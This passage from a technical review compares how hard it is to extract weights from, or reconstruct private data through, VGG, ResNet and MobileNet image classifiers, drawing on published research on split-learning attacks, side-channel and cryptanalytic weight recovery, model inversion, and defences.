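But for ResNet-20, Liu and colleagues built the exposed copy without the skip connections. Without this essential part, the attacker's copy does no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. Skip connections usually have no weights, so an attacker who knows the original design could restore them and fine-tune the network on a few images. Liu and colleagues report such a fine-tuning attack only for VGG-18, where even the full CIFAR-100 training set brought the exposed copy's accuracy to 65.59%. Without the same test on ResNet-20, the comparison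 doesn't show which network is harder to relearn.

### When the server copies the client's layers

In split learning, the client keeps the first layers of the network hidden from the server. With a copy of those layers, the server can run the finished model without the client or reconstruct the client's images. The server can't choose the layers' inputs and, during normal training, sees only the activations they output.

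Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), in *UnSplit*, assume that the server knows the design of the client's layers but has no images. If C is the client's part and x is a private image, the server receives C(x). It then looks for an image x′ and a set of weights for a copy C′ that minimise

‖C′(x′) − C(x)‖² + λ·TV(x′)

where TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the search prefers smooth images. The server starts with random weights and alternates between improving the image with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the image fixed. Finally, it joins C′ to its own layers.

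The difficulty is that many pairs of images and weights fit the same activations. Biases aside, an image twice as bright and first-layer weights half as large give exactly the same result. More hidden layers allow more such combinations, and the copies get worse as the cut moves deeper:

| Depth of the cut | MNIST (victim 98%) | Fashion-MNIST (victim 88%) | CIFAR-10 (victim 71%) |
|---|---|---|---|
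| 1 | 97.45% | 86.11% | 58.03% |
| 2 | 95.69% | 84.34% | 54.02% |
| 3 | 93.75% | 81.24% | 55.15% |
| 4 | 76.27% | 66.17% | 43.69% |
| 5 | 65.27% | 11.54% | 46.75% |
| 6 | 63.30% | 16.12% | 18.54% |

UnSplit seems to count ReLU and pooling steps separately, so a depth of six covers fewer layers than the number suggests. When a later paper compared its own attack with UnSplit on MNIST, it listed UnSplit's result for depth three under "one layer" and the result for depth six under "two layers". UnSplit attacked only small convolutional networks, so it does not compare VGG, ResNet and MobileNet.

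That later paper, *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023), introduced the Pseudo-Client Attack. The server needs a small labelled dataset but doesn't need to know the client's design. In the reverse of Train-ME, it attaches new early layers to its own trained layers, keeps its own layers fixed, and trains the new ones to classify the images correctly.

The full version trains the copy while the real training is still running. At each step, the server picks images with the same labels as the client's current batch, runs them through the copy and its own layers, and updates only the copy. Gao and Zhang found that a copy trained this way was more accurate than one trained against the finished server layers. For a VGG-16 with two hidden layers and 250 images per class, it reached 89.48% instead of 85.62%. A complete network trained on only those images reached 74.16%. EMGAN, the client's attack on the server,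 also did better when started early.

The attack also gets harder as the client keeps more of the network. For VGG, one "layer" here is a group of convolutions followed by pooling.

| Client's layers | VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 (victim 93.20%) | MobileNet on Tiny ImageNet (victim about 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.10% | 79.01% |
| 2 | 78.57% | 78.23% |
| 3 | – | 75.33% |
| 4 | – | 68.63% |

With two hidden layers, the attacker lost about 15 points on VGG-16 and two on MobileNet, the reverse of the order in the 2023 study. But these results don't show which design resists extraction better, because the networks used different datasets (one, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes), two layers make up a different share of each network, and the VGG-16 attacker had only 50 images per class. With 250 images per class, the loss on VGG-16 fell to about four points.

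The MobileNet may not have had separable convolutions. Gao and Zhang list it with 28.5 million parameters. With a 200-class output, the original MobileNet would have about 3.4 million, while the version that Howard and colleagues built with standard convolutions would have 28.5 million. Either the parameter count is wrong or the experiment used standard convolutions.

One experiment by Gao and Zhang changed the client's architecture but kept the dataset fixed. On Tiny ImageNet, with 50 images per class, the copy of the basic MobileNet client reached 74.52%. The copy reached 74.75% when the client had two more blocks and 73.70% when the client was wider. Extra layers before the cut made almost no difference, but moving the cut deeper into the network did. This may be because moving the cut also takes trained layers away from the server, whereas adding blocks to the client leaves the server's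 part unchanged. The result fits the suspicion that the position of the cut mattered in the 2023 comparison, but it is only one test, and the blocks it used have no skip connections.

Gao and Zhang also tried residual blocks, but only in the copy. When the victim was a VGG-16 client, a copy with the same design reached 88.90% and one made of residual blocks reached 84.96%. This shows that residual blocks were a poor substitute for VGG layers in the copy, but it doesn't show that a residual client is harder to copy.

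*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses two networks that differ only in their skip connections, ResNet-20 and PlainNet-20. However, it measures how well the server can reconstruct the client's images, and copying the client's layers is only a means to that end. In a preliminary test on ResNet-20, the researchers trained a copy of the client's layers against the server's layers, much as in the Pseudo-Client Attack. The copy fitted the server's own images about as well as the real client fitted its private ones, but it produced different activations, so the server could not use it to reconstruct the private images. Because a copy can classify well and still fail at reconstruction, a ranking of architectures for one goal needn't hold for the other.

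Zhu and colleagues also found that reconstruction gets harder when the network is cut at a deeper layer and when the client's part is narrower. ResNet-20 and VGG-11 differ in width, among other things, so even a server-side test comparing them would need to control for width.

### Two client models instead of one

*Model Rake* defends against a more powerful server, which can send its own inputs through the client's layers and see the resulting activations. The server can then train its copy to produce the same activations for the same inputs, without having to guess the images.

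The defence gives each client two versions of its layers and uses a secret rule to assign each example to one of them. During training, one additional loss pushes the two versions' outputs apart, and another keeps each version's outputs close together. A server that trains a single copy then has to imitate two different functions.

For linear models the result is easy to derive. Let the two versions be matrices A₁ and A₂, and let Σ₁ and Σ₂ be the sums of xxᵀ over the inputs assigned to each. The copy A with the smallest squared error satisfies

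A(Σ₁ + Σ₂) = A₁Σ₁ + A₂Σ₂

If Σ₁ = Σ₂ and their sum is invertible, A is the average of A₁ and A₂. If A₂ = −A₁ as well, the copy outputs zero for every input.

On Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest types from tables of measurements, the copy's accuracy fell from 78.99% to 36.87%, while the real model's stayed at about 80%. When the server's operator knew about the two versions, but not which examples went to which, training two copies reached only 33.32%. Another attack worth trying is to sort the activations into two groups and train one copy on each, which might work because the defence pushes the two sets of outputs apart.

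*Model Rake* also varied the client's depth from one to five layers, and the defence worked about equally well at every depth. Under two weaker defences, which add noise to the activations or delete the smallest ones, the copy's accuracy rose at first as the client got deeper and then levelled off. In UnSplit and the Pseudo-Client Attack, by contrast, a deeper cut hurt the attacker. The results probably differ because the server in *Model Rake* has the correct activations for every input it chooses. All the networks in *Model Rake* were fully connected and used tabular data, so the experiments don't test convolutions or skip connections.

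None of the server-side studies ran the same copying attack on VGG, MobileNet and ResNet with the same data, so they don't show whether the ranking holds when the client hides the early layers. It might reverse, because in the layer-resetting experiments VGGs depended most on their early layers, while the important blocks of ResNets were more spread out.

The phone scheme that seals the first four layers is the closest test of this idea, and there the attacker still lost more on the ResNets. But that attacker could replace the sealed layers with early layers from a public model, which are often much like the victim's. The VGG might be harder to extract for a server that had to start from random weights.

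## Is it harder to recover the exact weights of a residual network?

The attacks described so far train a surrogate to behave like the victim. An attacker can also try to solve for the victim's weights directly, treating them as unknowns in a system of equations. A surrogate may match the victim on test images but differ on other inputs, whereas recovering the weights gives the attacker a functionally equivalent copy. The difficulty of recovering them depends heavily on the network's depth and number of weights, and not on whether its design learns well from 1,000 images.

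### Two layers and the problem of signs

For a single linear layer, one gradient of the output is the full answer. Milli and colleagues extended this to a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ·max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

where Aᵢ is the list of weights going into hidden neuron i and wᵢ is the weight coming out of it. The gradient at x is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the neurons that are switched on there. It stays constant until x crosses a boundary where a neuron switches, then jumps by that neuron's wᵢAᵢ. The attacker picks a random line through the input space, finds the jumps by repeatedly halving an interval, and reads off one neuron per jump.

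The attacker can't tell from a jump alone whether the neuron switched on or off, so they know wᵢAᵢ only up to its sign. Milli and colleagues determine the signs by querying the model for its outputs at 2h points, where h is the number of hidden neurons, but a client in split training can't make these queries.

However, if the network has no biases and the lists Aᵢ are linearly independent, as Milli and colleagues assume, two more gradients would be enough to determine the signs. Take f(x) = 3·max(x₁, 0) − 2·max(x₂, 0). The jumps are (3, 0) and (0, 2), each with an unknown sign. The gradient at (1, 1) is (3, −2), which can only be (3, 0) + (0, −2), so both neurons are on at that point and the attacker knows both products. The second neuron is on even though its product points away from (1, 1), so its outgoing weight must be negative. Without biases, neurons that are off at x are on at −x,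 so the gradients at these two points determine every sign.

The same reasoning applies to split training if the server's weights stay fixed. A client who subtracts the server's answers for two labels gets the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which has the same form as the gradient above. The last two layers of VGG-11 for CIFAR-10 are a network of this kind, with 512 inputs and 512 hidden neurons, plus biases. A client could in principle solve for their weights, although ordinary training can already replace those two layers without any loss of accuracy.

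Depth is the larger obstacle to recovering exact weights. Milli and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to networks with one more layer. For bigger networks, they trained a surrogate on both the victim's gradients and its outputs. On CIFAR-10, adding gradients cut the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy about tenfold for both VGG-11 and ResNet-18, so neither design had a clear advantage. When the surrogate and victim had different designs, the benefit was less consistent. Gradients still cut queries tenfold when a VGG-11 copied a ResNet-18, but helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG-11.

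### Which networks have attackers solved from queries?

An attacker who sees only raw class scores can find the points where neurons switch on or off by changing the input slightly and estimating gradients. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the boundaries between linear regions usually determine a fully connected network's design and weights. In practice, their algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

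Two later attacks need less information, using only the labels a network outputs. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) recovered fully connected networks with up to about 100,000 parameters, but the number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a polynomial-time method.

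Convolutions help the attacker in one respect, because each output depends on only a small window of the input and so most of the weights an attacker recovers are zero. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) show that an attacker can use the pattern of zeros to work out the filter size and how far the filter moves at each step. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, so keeping the design secret would not have protected these networks. They define a convolutional network as a plain chain of layers, and the earlier attacks they build on include one on VGG-style networks.

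Max-pooling is harder to handle, because a neuron can switch on or off without affecting the output if another value in its pooling window is larger. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) shows that this breaks a leading label-only method for fully connected networks. The newer attacks on convolutional networks get around the problem by also using the points where two values in a window tie for the maximum.

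Coqueret and colleagues also recovered a shortened version of the first MobileNet, which has depthwise-separable convolutions but no skip connections. They combined queries with electromagnetic signals from the chip that show whether a neuron is on. Their copy had a fidelity of 88.4%, while a network trained on the same random queries reached 21.1%. Separable convolutions therefore don't prevent extraction by themselves. But the shortened network has 5,234 parameters, while the original has 4.2 million, and the result assumes that the attacker always reads the signal correctly.

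Skip connections don't rule out exact recovery either. Rolnick and Körding expected their method to extend to them with slight changes. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the effective weights of a block with two skip connections, using only chosen inputs and their outputs. (Transformers are the networks behind current language models.)

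In principle, a skip connection could even make the equations easier. In a plain chain, the point where a neuron switches reveals its incoming weights only up to a common factor, whose sign the attacker must find separately. In a ResNet block, the ReLU after the addition receives

xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ

where h is the list of activations inside the block. The weight on xᵢ is always 1, so an attacker who can separate the two terms gets the scale and sign of the other weights as well. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) studies how skip connections change which sets of weights compute the same function, but for polynomial activations instead of ReLU. A proof that the weights are identifiable also doesn't tell an attacker how many queries it takes to find them.

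Deeper networks are harder to recover, with or without skip connections, because the attacker solves one layer at a time and errors in each layer carry into the next. When Coqueret and colleagues attacked a fully connected network, the largest weight error grew about 3,000-fold between the first and fourth layers, but it didn't grow when they assumed perfect knowledge of the earlier layers. They report that the best attack on a network with eight hidden layers recovers 95% of the weights in each layer, while earlier methods failed beyond the third layer. Nobody seems to have recovered all the weights of a ResNet-20 or MobileNetV2 from queries alone.

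### Power measurements: VGG-11 is easier

Someone who holds the device can also measure how much power the chip uses. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measurements could reveal the weights of every layer in a trained network. They simulated the measurements without noise and assumed that the attacker knows the architecture. The attack starts at the first layer because the attacker needs each layer's weights to calculate the inputs to the next.

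| Network | Layers | Weights | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 0.55 million | 5,000 | about the victim's accuracy (84.45%) |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 | the victim's accuracy (92.78%) |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | 200,000 | fails in the last layer but one |

The VGG-11 copy was as accurate as the victim but not exact. Many of its weights in the second-to-last layer were wrong, but these have no effect because they multiply inputs that are always zero. For the small network, even 150,000 measurements were not enough to recover every weight exactly.

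VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so Qaiss and colleagues attribute the difference to depth. To tell two possible values of a weight apart, an attacker needs to observe the weight multiplying many different inputs. A classifier gradually discards the differences between images of the same class, so the inputs to later layers vary less. In VGG-11, the second layer took 500 measurements, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000.

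Qaiss and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but it must slow down. If the number doubled with every layer after the second, the eleventh would need 256,000 measurements, but 20,000 were enough. VGG-11 has three more layers than the small network and needed four times as many measurements. At that rate, a 21-layer network would need about two million. Three of ResNet-18's 21 layers are 1×1 convolutions on skip connections, so its longest path has only 18, which lowers the estimate to about 500,000. Both estimates are well above 200,000, so depth could explain the failure without any protective effect from skip connections. But two networks are weak evidence for a trend, and Qaiss and colleagues did not test a plain network as deep as ResNet-18.

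This attack poses little practical threat to VGG-11. With a realistic amount of noise, it recovered only 33.9% of the first-layer weights of EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, from 12.24 million simulated measurements.

An incomplete recovery can still be useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered, gave the rest new random weights and trained the network on labelled images. For the small network, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the more layers they had, the fewer images they needed to come within 1.1 points of the victim's accuracy. Altered images made with the resulting copies also fooled the victim more often.

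An attacker who uses power measurements and gets stuck partway through the network is in much the same position as a client in split training. The attack on ResNet-18 failed so late that the attacker would have little of the network left to replace. An attacker could therefore fail to recover a whole ResNet and still get a good copy of it.

### Leaked memory bits: the ResNets are easier

Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, found the opposite order using a different kind of leak. Their attacker runs a program on the same machine as the victim model and exploits a weakness in the memory chips to infer some bits of the model's weights. In the longest attack, on ResNet-18, they recovered the leading bit of about 90% of the eight-bit weights and all eight bits of 55% to 63%.

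The attacker then trains a surrogate on 4,096 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Fully recovered weights stay fixed, and partly recovered ones must stay within the range their known bits allow. Rakin and colleagues tested the surrogate by using it to make altered images and measuring the share that the victim still classified correctly. A low share means the attack succeeded.

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 |
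|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's accuracy | 93.16% | 93.11% | 89.96% |
| Surrogate's accuracy, no leaked bits | 72.68% | 72.59% | 70.90% |
| Surrogate's accuracy, leading bits only | 88.65% | 89.42% | 79.84% |
| Surrogate's accuracy, all leaked bits | 89.15% | 88.02% | 84.67% |
| Altered images classified correctly, leading bits only | 2.21% | 2.12% | 26.44% |
| Altered images classified correctly, all leaked bits | 1.89% | 1.69% | 17.20% |
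| Altered images classified correctly, attacker has every weight | 0.00% | 0.00% | 4.63% |

On the ResNets, the surrogates came within about two points of the result for an attacker with full knowledge. On VGG-11, they fell 13 points short with all the leaked bits and 22 points short with only the leading bits.

That gap is in how well the attacker can fool the victim, and the networks are much closer in the surrogate's accuracy. With all the leaked bits, the surrogate lost 5.3 points on VGG-11, 4.0 on ResNet-18 and 5.1 on ResNet-34. VGG-11's loss stood out, at 10.1 points, only when the attacker used the leading bits alone. Rakin and colleagues also note that VGG is known to resist altered images well, which fits the 4.63% that remained even when the attacker had every weight.

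The row without leaked bits is also relevant to the split experiments, which have no baseline for a complete ResNet-20 trained only on the attacker's images. In that row, both ResNets did slightly better than VGG-11 with about 4,100 images, so residual networks don't seem to learn worse from small datasets in general. However, ResNet-18 is far wider than ResNet-20, and the split attacker had only 1,000 images.

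### Why the two orders differ

Depth affects the power attack because the attacker needs each layer's weights to attack the next. The memory attack can read bits from any layer without knowing the earlier layers. Rakin and colleagues used this attack to recover at least 88% of the leading bits in every layer of ResNet-18, so the network's depth gave it no special protection.

The memory attack's success depends on how much remains unknown when training starts. The VGG-11 in *DeepSteal* has 132 million weights, while ResNet-18 has 11 million. If the attacker misses a tenth of the leading bits, about 13 million weights in VGG-11 have no known leading bit, compared with 1.1 million in ResNet-18. The attacker has the same 4,096 images to make up for the missing information in either case. The VGG-11 in *DeepSteal* is also almost fourteen times as large as the one in the power study, and a smaller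 VGG-11 might have been much easier to copy.

Rakin and colleagues also appear to have applied the leak rates they measured on ResNet-18 to all three networks. This VGG-11 is twelve times as large as ResNet-18, so reading the same share of it would presumably take longer, and the table may understate how hard it is to attack.

The two studies also define success differently. Qaiss and colleagues count the measurements needed to match the victim's accuracy, while the 13-to-22-point gap in *DeepSteal* is in how well the copy helps to fool the victim. Neither experiment isolates the effect of skip connections, and each study's ranking of the networks can be explained without them.

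ResNet-20 is about as deep as ResNet-18 but has only 0.27 million weights. If resistance depends on depth and weight count, ResNet-20 should resist the power attack fairly well but the memory attack poorly, since an attacker missing a tenth of the leading bits would have only about 27,000 weights left to determine.

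## Can an owner protect the hidden part by choosing the architecture?

An owner who wants to keep the hidden part secret could train a ResNet-20 instead of a VGG-11. The two networks are about equally accurate on CIFAR-10. The owner could also keep VGG-11 and put more of it on the server, since Train-ME did badly when the server kept eight units. But both choices affect how well the clients' images are protected.

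### Hiding more layers exposes the clients' images

*Model inversion* is an attack that reconstructs private data from a network or its outputs. In split training, the attacker is the server, which receives the activations a = C(x) and tries to recover the image x. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) describes two methods. The server can search for an image whose activations are close to those it received, or train a second network to turn activations back into images.

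In the 2023 extraction study, Li and colleagues used the second method. The server trained an inversion network G on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of its own, then applied it to the activations that clients sent. The measure of success is the mean squared error (MSE) between the original image x and the reconstruction x̂ = G(a):

MSE = average of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² over all pixel values

A higher error means better protection. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.02 means a typical value is off by about 14% of the full range. Guessing the average colour everywhere would give an error of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10.

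As the server kept more layers, extraction accuracy fell, but so did the reconstruction error, because activations that have passed through fewer layers are closer to the original picture. For VGG-11, the error was 0.0217 with four hidden units and 0.0114 with five. In their earlier *ResSFL* study, Li and colleagues had set 0.02 as the target. By that standard, VGG-11 at N = 5 already exposes the clients' images, while an attacker can still copy the hidden part almost perfectly. No choice of N protects both. (The numbers depend on the set-up. In the EMGAN study, Li and colleagues judged the same cut safe at a stricter threshold of 0.025.)

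There are no published reconstruction errors for ResNet-20 or MobileNetV2 at the cuts used in 2023, but *ResSFL* gives an idea of how hard these networks are to defend. In that method, an expert first trains the client's layers against a simulated inversion attack and penalises them when the attack succeeds. A *bottleneck*, a pair of convolutions, also squeezes the activations into a few channels. Li and colleagues tuned each network towards an error of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, then moved the client's layers to CIFAR-100:

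| Network | Client's units | Bottleneck channels | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 2 | 8 | 68.5% | 67.5% | 0.050 |
| VGG-11 | 3 | 12 | 68.5% | 67.8% | 0.038 |
| ResNet-20 | 3 | 1 | 67.8% | 62.0% | 0.048 |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 2 | 67.8% | 65.6% | 0.043 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 | 2 | 71.4% | 70.9% | 0.037 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 4 | 71.4% | 70.8% | 0.062 |

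Protection added the most overhead to ResNet-20, possibly because its early grids are large. A single 32×32 channel holds 1,024 numbers, whereas eight of VGG-11's 8×8 channels hold 512 in total.

The second row also suggests that an owner might get both kinds of protection without changing the architecture. A VGG-11 with three units on the client has eight on the server, and Train-ME did badly when the server held eight units. Protecting the clients' images lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. But nobody seems to have run an extraction attack on a network defended this way. The method also needs a suitable dataset for preparing the client's layers. When the expert prepared them on CIFAR-100 and the clients then trained on CIFAR-10, the error was only 0.005.

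### Skip connections and reconstructed faces

Another kind of model inversion starts from a complete trained model instead of a client's activations. Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, studied an attacker who has all the weights of a face classifier and wants to know what the people in its training data look like. The attacker uses an image generator G that turns a list of numbers w into a realistic face, and adjusts w by gradient descent to minimise

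−log P(y | G(w))

where P is the probability the classifier gives to person y. The gradients have to travel back through the whole classifier. Skip connections give them a direct path, so Koh and colleagues expected these connections to help the attacker.

They removed the skip connections from one stage of a network at a time, retrained it and attacked it again. A reconstruction counted as successful if a separate classifier, trained on the same people, recognised the right person. They compared versions with similar accuracy because more accurate models tend to leak more. Removing the skip connections from the last stage lowered the success rate by about 10 to 15 percentage points on ResNets and EfficientNet-B0, and by 30 to 35 on DenseNets. The last stage usually mattered most, but on ResNet-34, removing the connections from the second stage had a slightly larger effect.

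This protection can lower accuracy. ResNet-101's fell from 94.86% to 92.40%, and DenseNet-201's from 94.32% to 74.25%. One remedy was to keep the skip connections for the first five epochs and train without them for the other 95. With this schedule, ResNet-34 lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, and the attack's success fell from 90.78% to 81.65%.

Koh and colleagues also tested RepVGG, which trains with skip connections and then merges them into ordinary convolutions. The merged network is a plain chain, but it was just as vulnerable because it computes the same function and therefore returns the same gradients. So rewriting a trained hidden part as an equivalent plain network would not change the answers to gradient queries.

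The same attack succeeded on 49% to 56% of reconstructions for two VGGs, compared with 83% to 91% for the ResNets. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, casts doubt on the measure behind this apparently large advantage for plain networks. It found that many "successful" reconstructions look nothing like the person, but the second classifier misidentifies them in the same way as the first. The researchers therefore used Gemini 2.0, a language model that can also process images, to judge whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. In a check against human judgements, it recognised 95% of the matches and rejected 77% of the non-matches.

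For ResNet-101, the two measures gave these results:

| Version of ResNet-101 | Model accuracy | Attack success, second classifier | Attack success, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.86% | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| No skip connections in last stage | 92.98% | 43.47% | 19.46% |
| Skip connections there for first epochs only | 94.16% | 42.52% | 18.44% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21% | 16.56% | 10.54% |

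(For the third row, Koh and colleagues had reported a success rate of 77.26% by the older measure, at the same model accuracy. The reason for the difference is unclear.)

Removing the skip connections still helps, but by 9 points instead of 41. Ho and colleagues suggest that the older measure exaggerated the benefit because images that fool a network with skip connections are more likely to fool other networks too. Negative label smoothing protected the data better without changing the architecture. It sets the training targets slightly above 1 for the correct class and slightly below 0 for the wrong classes.

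The advantage of plain networks also disappears in their results on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. In four comparisons between VGG-16 and a 152-layer residual network, Gemini recognised the right person at least as often in the reconstructions from VGG-16. In one comparison the rates were 55% for VGG-16 and 45% for the residual network, whereas the older measure gave 63% for VGG-16 and 78% for the residual network. On another face dataset, MobileNetV2 leaked the most of six networks, with a success rate of 47%, while the other five were between 27% and 30%.

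### What if skip connections protect weights but expose data?

The face experiments apply to split training only by analogy. In those experiments, the attacker has a complete model and looks for an image typical of one person, whereas an attacking server tries to recover the particular image that produced the activations it received.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *PEEL the Layers and Find Yourself*, studied something closer to the server's attack. Their method, PEEL, starts from the output of a residual block and works backwards, one block at a time, using the known weights. If the block computes

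y = Wₛx + W₂·ReLU(W₁x)

the attacker writes p for the output of the ReLU and n for the amounts it cut off, so that W₁x = p − n. Neither p nor n can be negative, and at each position at least one of them is zero. The attacker then looks for the x, p and n that meet these conditions and best reproduce y. The skip connection makes this easier because x also enters y directly, without passing through the ReLU.

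PEEL recovered images from deep residual networks but failed on VGG-16, VGG-19 and AlexNet, because it relies on skip connections. Other attacks can still work on plain networks. The trained inversion network in *ResSFL* reconstructed images from an undefended VGG-11 with an error of 0.005. PEEL worked best on networks with random weights. On pretrained ones, its average errors on face photographs were between 0.04 and 0.09 when converted to a 0-to-1 scale, which would be high enough to meet the *ResSFL* target. However, those reconstructions started much deeper in the network than a client's cut would be.

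Even if skip connections did protect weights and expose data, one network might suit both the owner and the clients. The server reconstructs images through the client's layers, while a thief has to replace the hidden part, so the network could use plain layers before the cut and residual blocks after it.

The attack on complete models complicates this, because the last stage is on the server. The server could run that attack at any time, since it averages the clients' layers and so already has the whole model. A client would first have to copy the hidden part well enough. Keeping the weights secret therefore also helps to protect each client's data from the other clients, and a residual last stage could put that data at greater risk once the weights are no longer secret.

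### Penalising the client's weights

Li and colleagues proposed a defence that does not change the architecture. During training, they add a penalty to the loss,

L + λ·Σ|w|

where the sum runs over the weights in the client's layers. This is *L1 regularisation*. It pushes weights towards zero, which limits how much useful information the client's layers can extract from an image. Most of Train-ME's success depends on those layers. With five hidden units of VGG-11 and 1,000 images, the results were:

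| Strength λ | Victim | Surrogate | Gap | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.71% | 90.23% | 1.48 | 0.0114 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43% | 87.45% | 2.98 | 0.0270 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37% | 82.18% | 6.19 | 0.0239 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00% | 76.45% | 8.55 | 0.0145 |

A penalty strength of 0.0001 lowers the accuracy of the owner's model by 3.3 points and the surrogate's by 8.1. The penalty also makes the clients' images harder to reconstruct, which hiding more layers does not, but most of that benefit disappears at the highest strength.

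L1 regularisation works much less well when the server keeps only four units. The same strength then lowers the victim's accuracy by 3.6 points, and the surrogate still comes within 1.7 points of the victim. In the EMGAN study, Li and colleagues criticise the defence for sacrificing too much accuracy. Switching to ResNet-20 avoids that loss, but without figures for its surrogate we can't say how much it would protect the owner.

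### Withholding gradients from suspicious clients

The EMGAN study proposes another defence, in which the server returns gradients to a client only if the client's training loss is above a set multiple of the average. This works because an EMGAN attacker's loss is usually much lower than an honest client's.

With this defence, EMGAN's accuracy fell by about 8 points to 75% for an attacker with a few images, and by 43 points to 38% for an attacker with none. An attacker with 50 images reached 76% by starting early, without any generated images, so the defence seems to remove most of what an attacker with a few images gains from gradient queries.

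This defence fails when honest clients also have little data, as they might if each client is a phone, because their losses then look much like the attacker's. An attacker might also be able to raise their own loss by sending some wrong labels. The defence also can't stop Train-ME, which needs no gradients.

### Would the advantage survive a more determined attacker?

An attacker can try several attacks quickly. Li and colleagues timed their five attacks on a VGG-11 with eight hidden units, using one consumer graphics card. Train-ME took about five minutes and gradient matching about an hour and a half. Running all five would take a little over two hours, so an architecture that resists only some of them, as MobileNetV2 did, gives the owner little protection.

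The attacker may also have more than the 1,000 images used in the ResNet comparison, especially if several clients pool their images. That would weaken any resistance that comes from a shortage of examples.

The attacker also doesn't have to rebuild the residual blocks, since Train-ME still worked on VGG-11 when the surrogate's design was slightly wrong. They could attach wider layers to the client's part of ResNet-20, or adapt layers from a public model. A different surrogate would help if the original layers are hard to train on a small dataset, but it would help less if the features at the cut still need more processing. Testing a few such surrogates on ResNet-20 would take little compute.

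A bigger threat to the owner may come after training, when clients presumably want to use the model they helped build. If the server returns predictions, an attacker can use established query attacks and still has the client's layers. Li and colleagues found that such attacks on VGG-11, using only images from CIFAR-100, produced very accurate surrogates even when the server kept many layers. An attacker with no images succeeded at N = 5 with two million queries. Studies of whole-model copying found no consistent difference between plain and residual networks, so there is little reason to expect ResNet-20 to resist these attacks much better than VGG-11.

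### Designing a network to resist extraction

Few researchers seem to have designed an architecture to make extraction harder. *MISLEADER* (2025) defends a model with an ensemble of distilled models, which are several networks trained to imitate another one. The survey by Zhao and colleagues cites methods that obfuscate a deployed model or its weights. The closest examples of such a design are TEESlice and the deeper DARTS cells, neither of which relies on skip connections for protection. TEESlice confines private knowledge to small sealed pieces, and the deeper DARTS cells resisted copying better than the original.

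For split training, an owner could work out how many layers of each candidate architecture must sit on the client to meet the EMGAN study's reconstruction limit, then run every available attack on the layers left for the server. VGG-11 needed six client layers to meet the limit on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. Nobody has published the corresponding numbers for ResNet-20 or MobileNetV2, so we don't know how much of either network an owner could hide while still protecting the clients' images.
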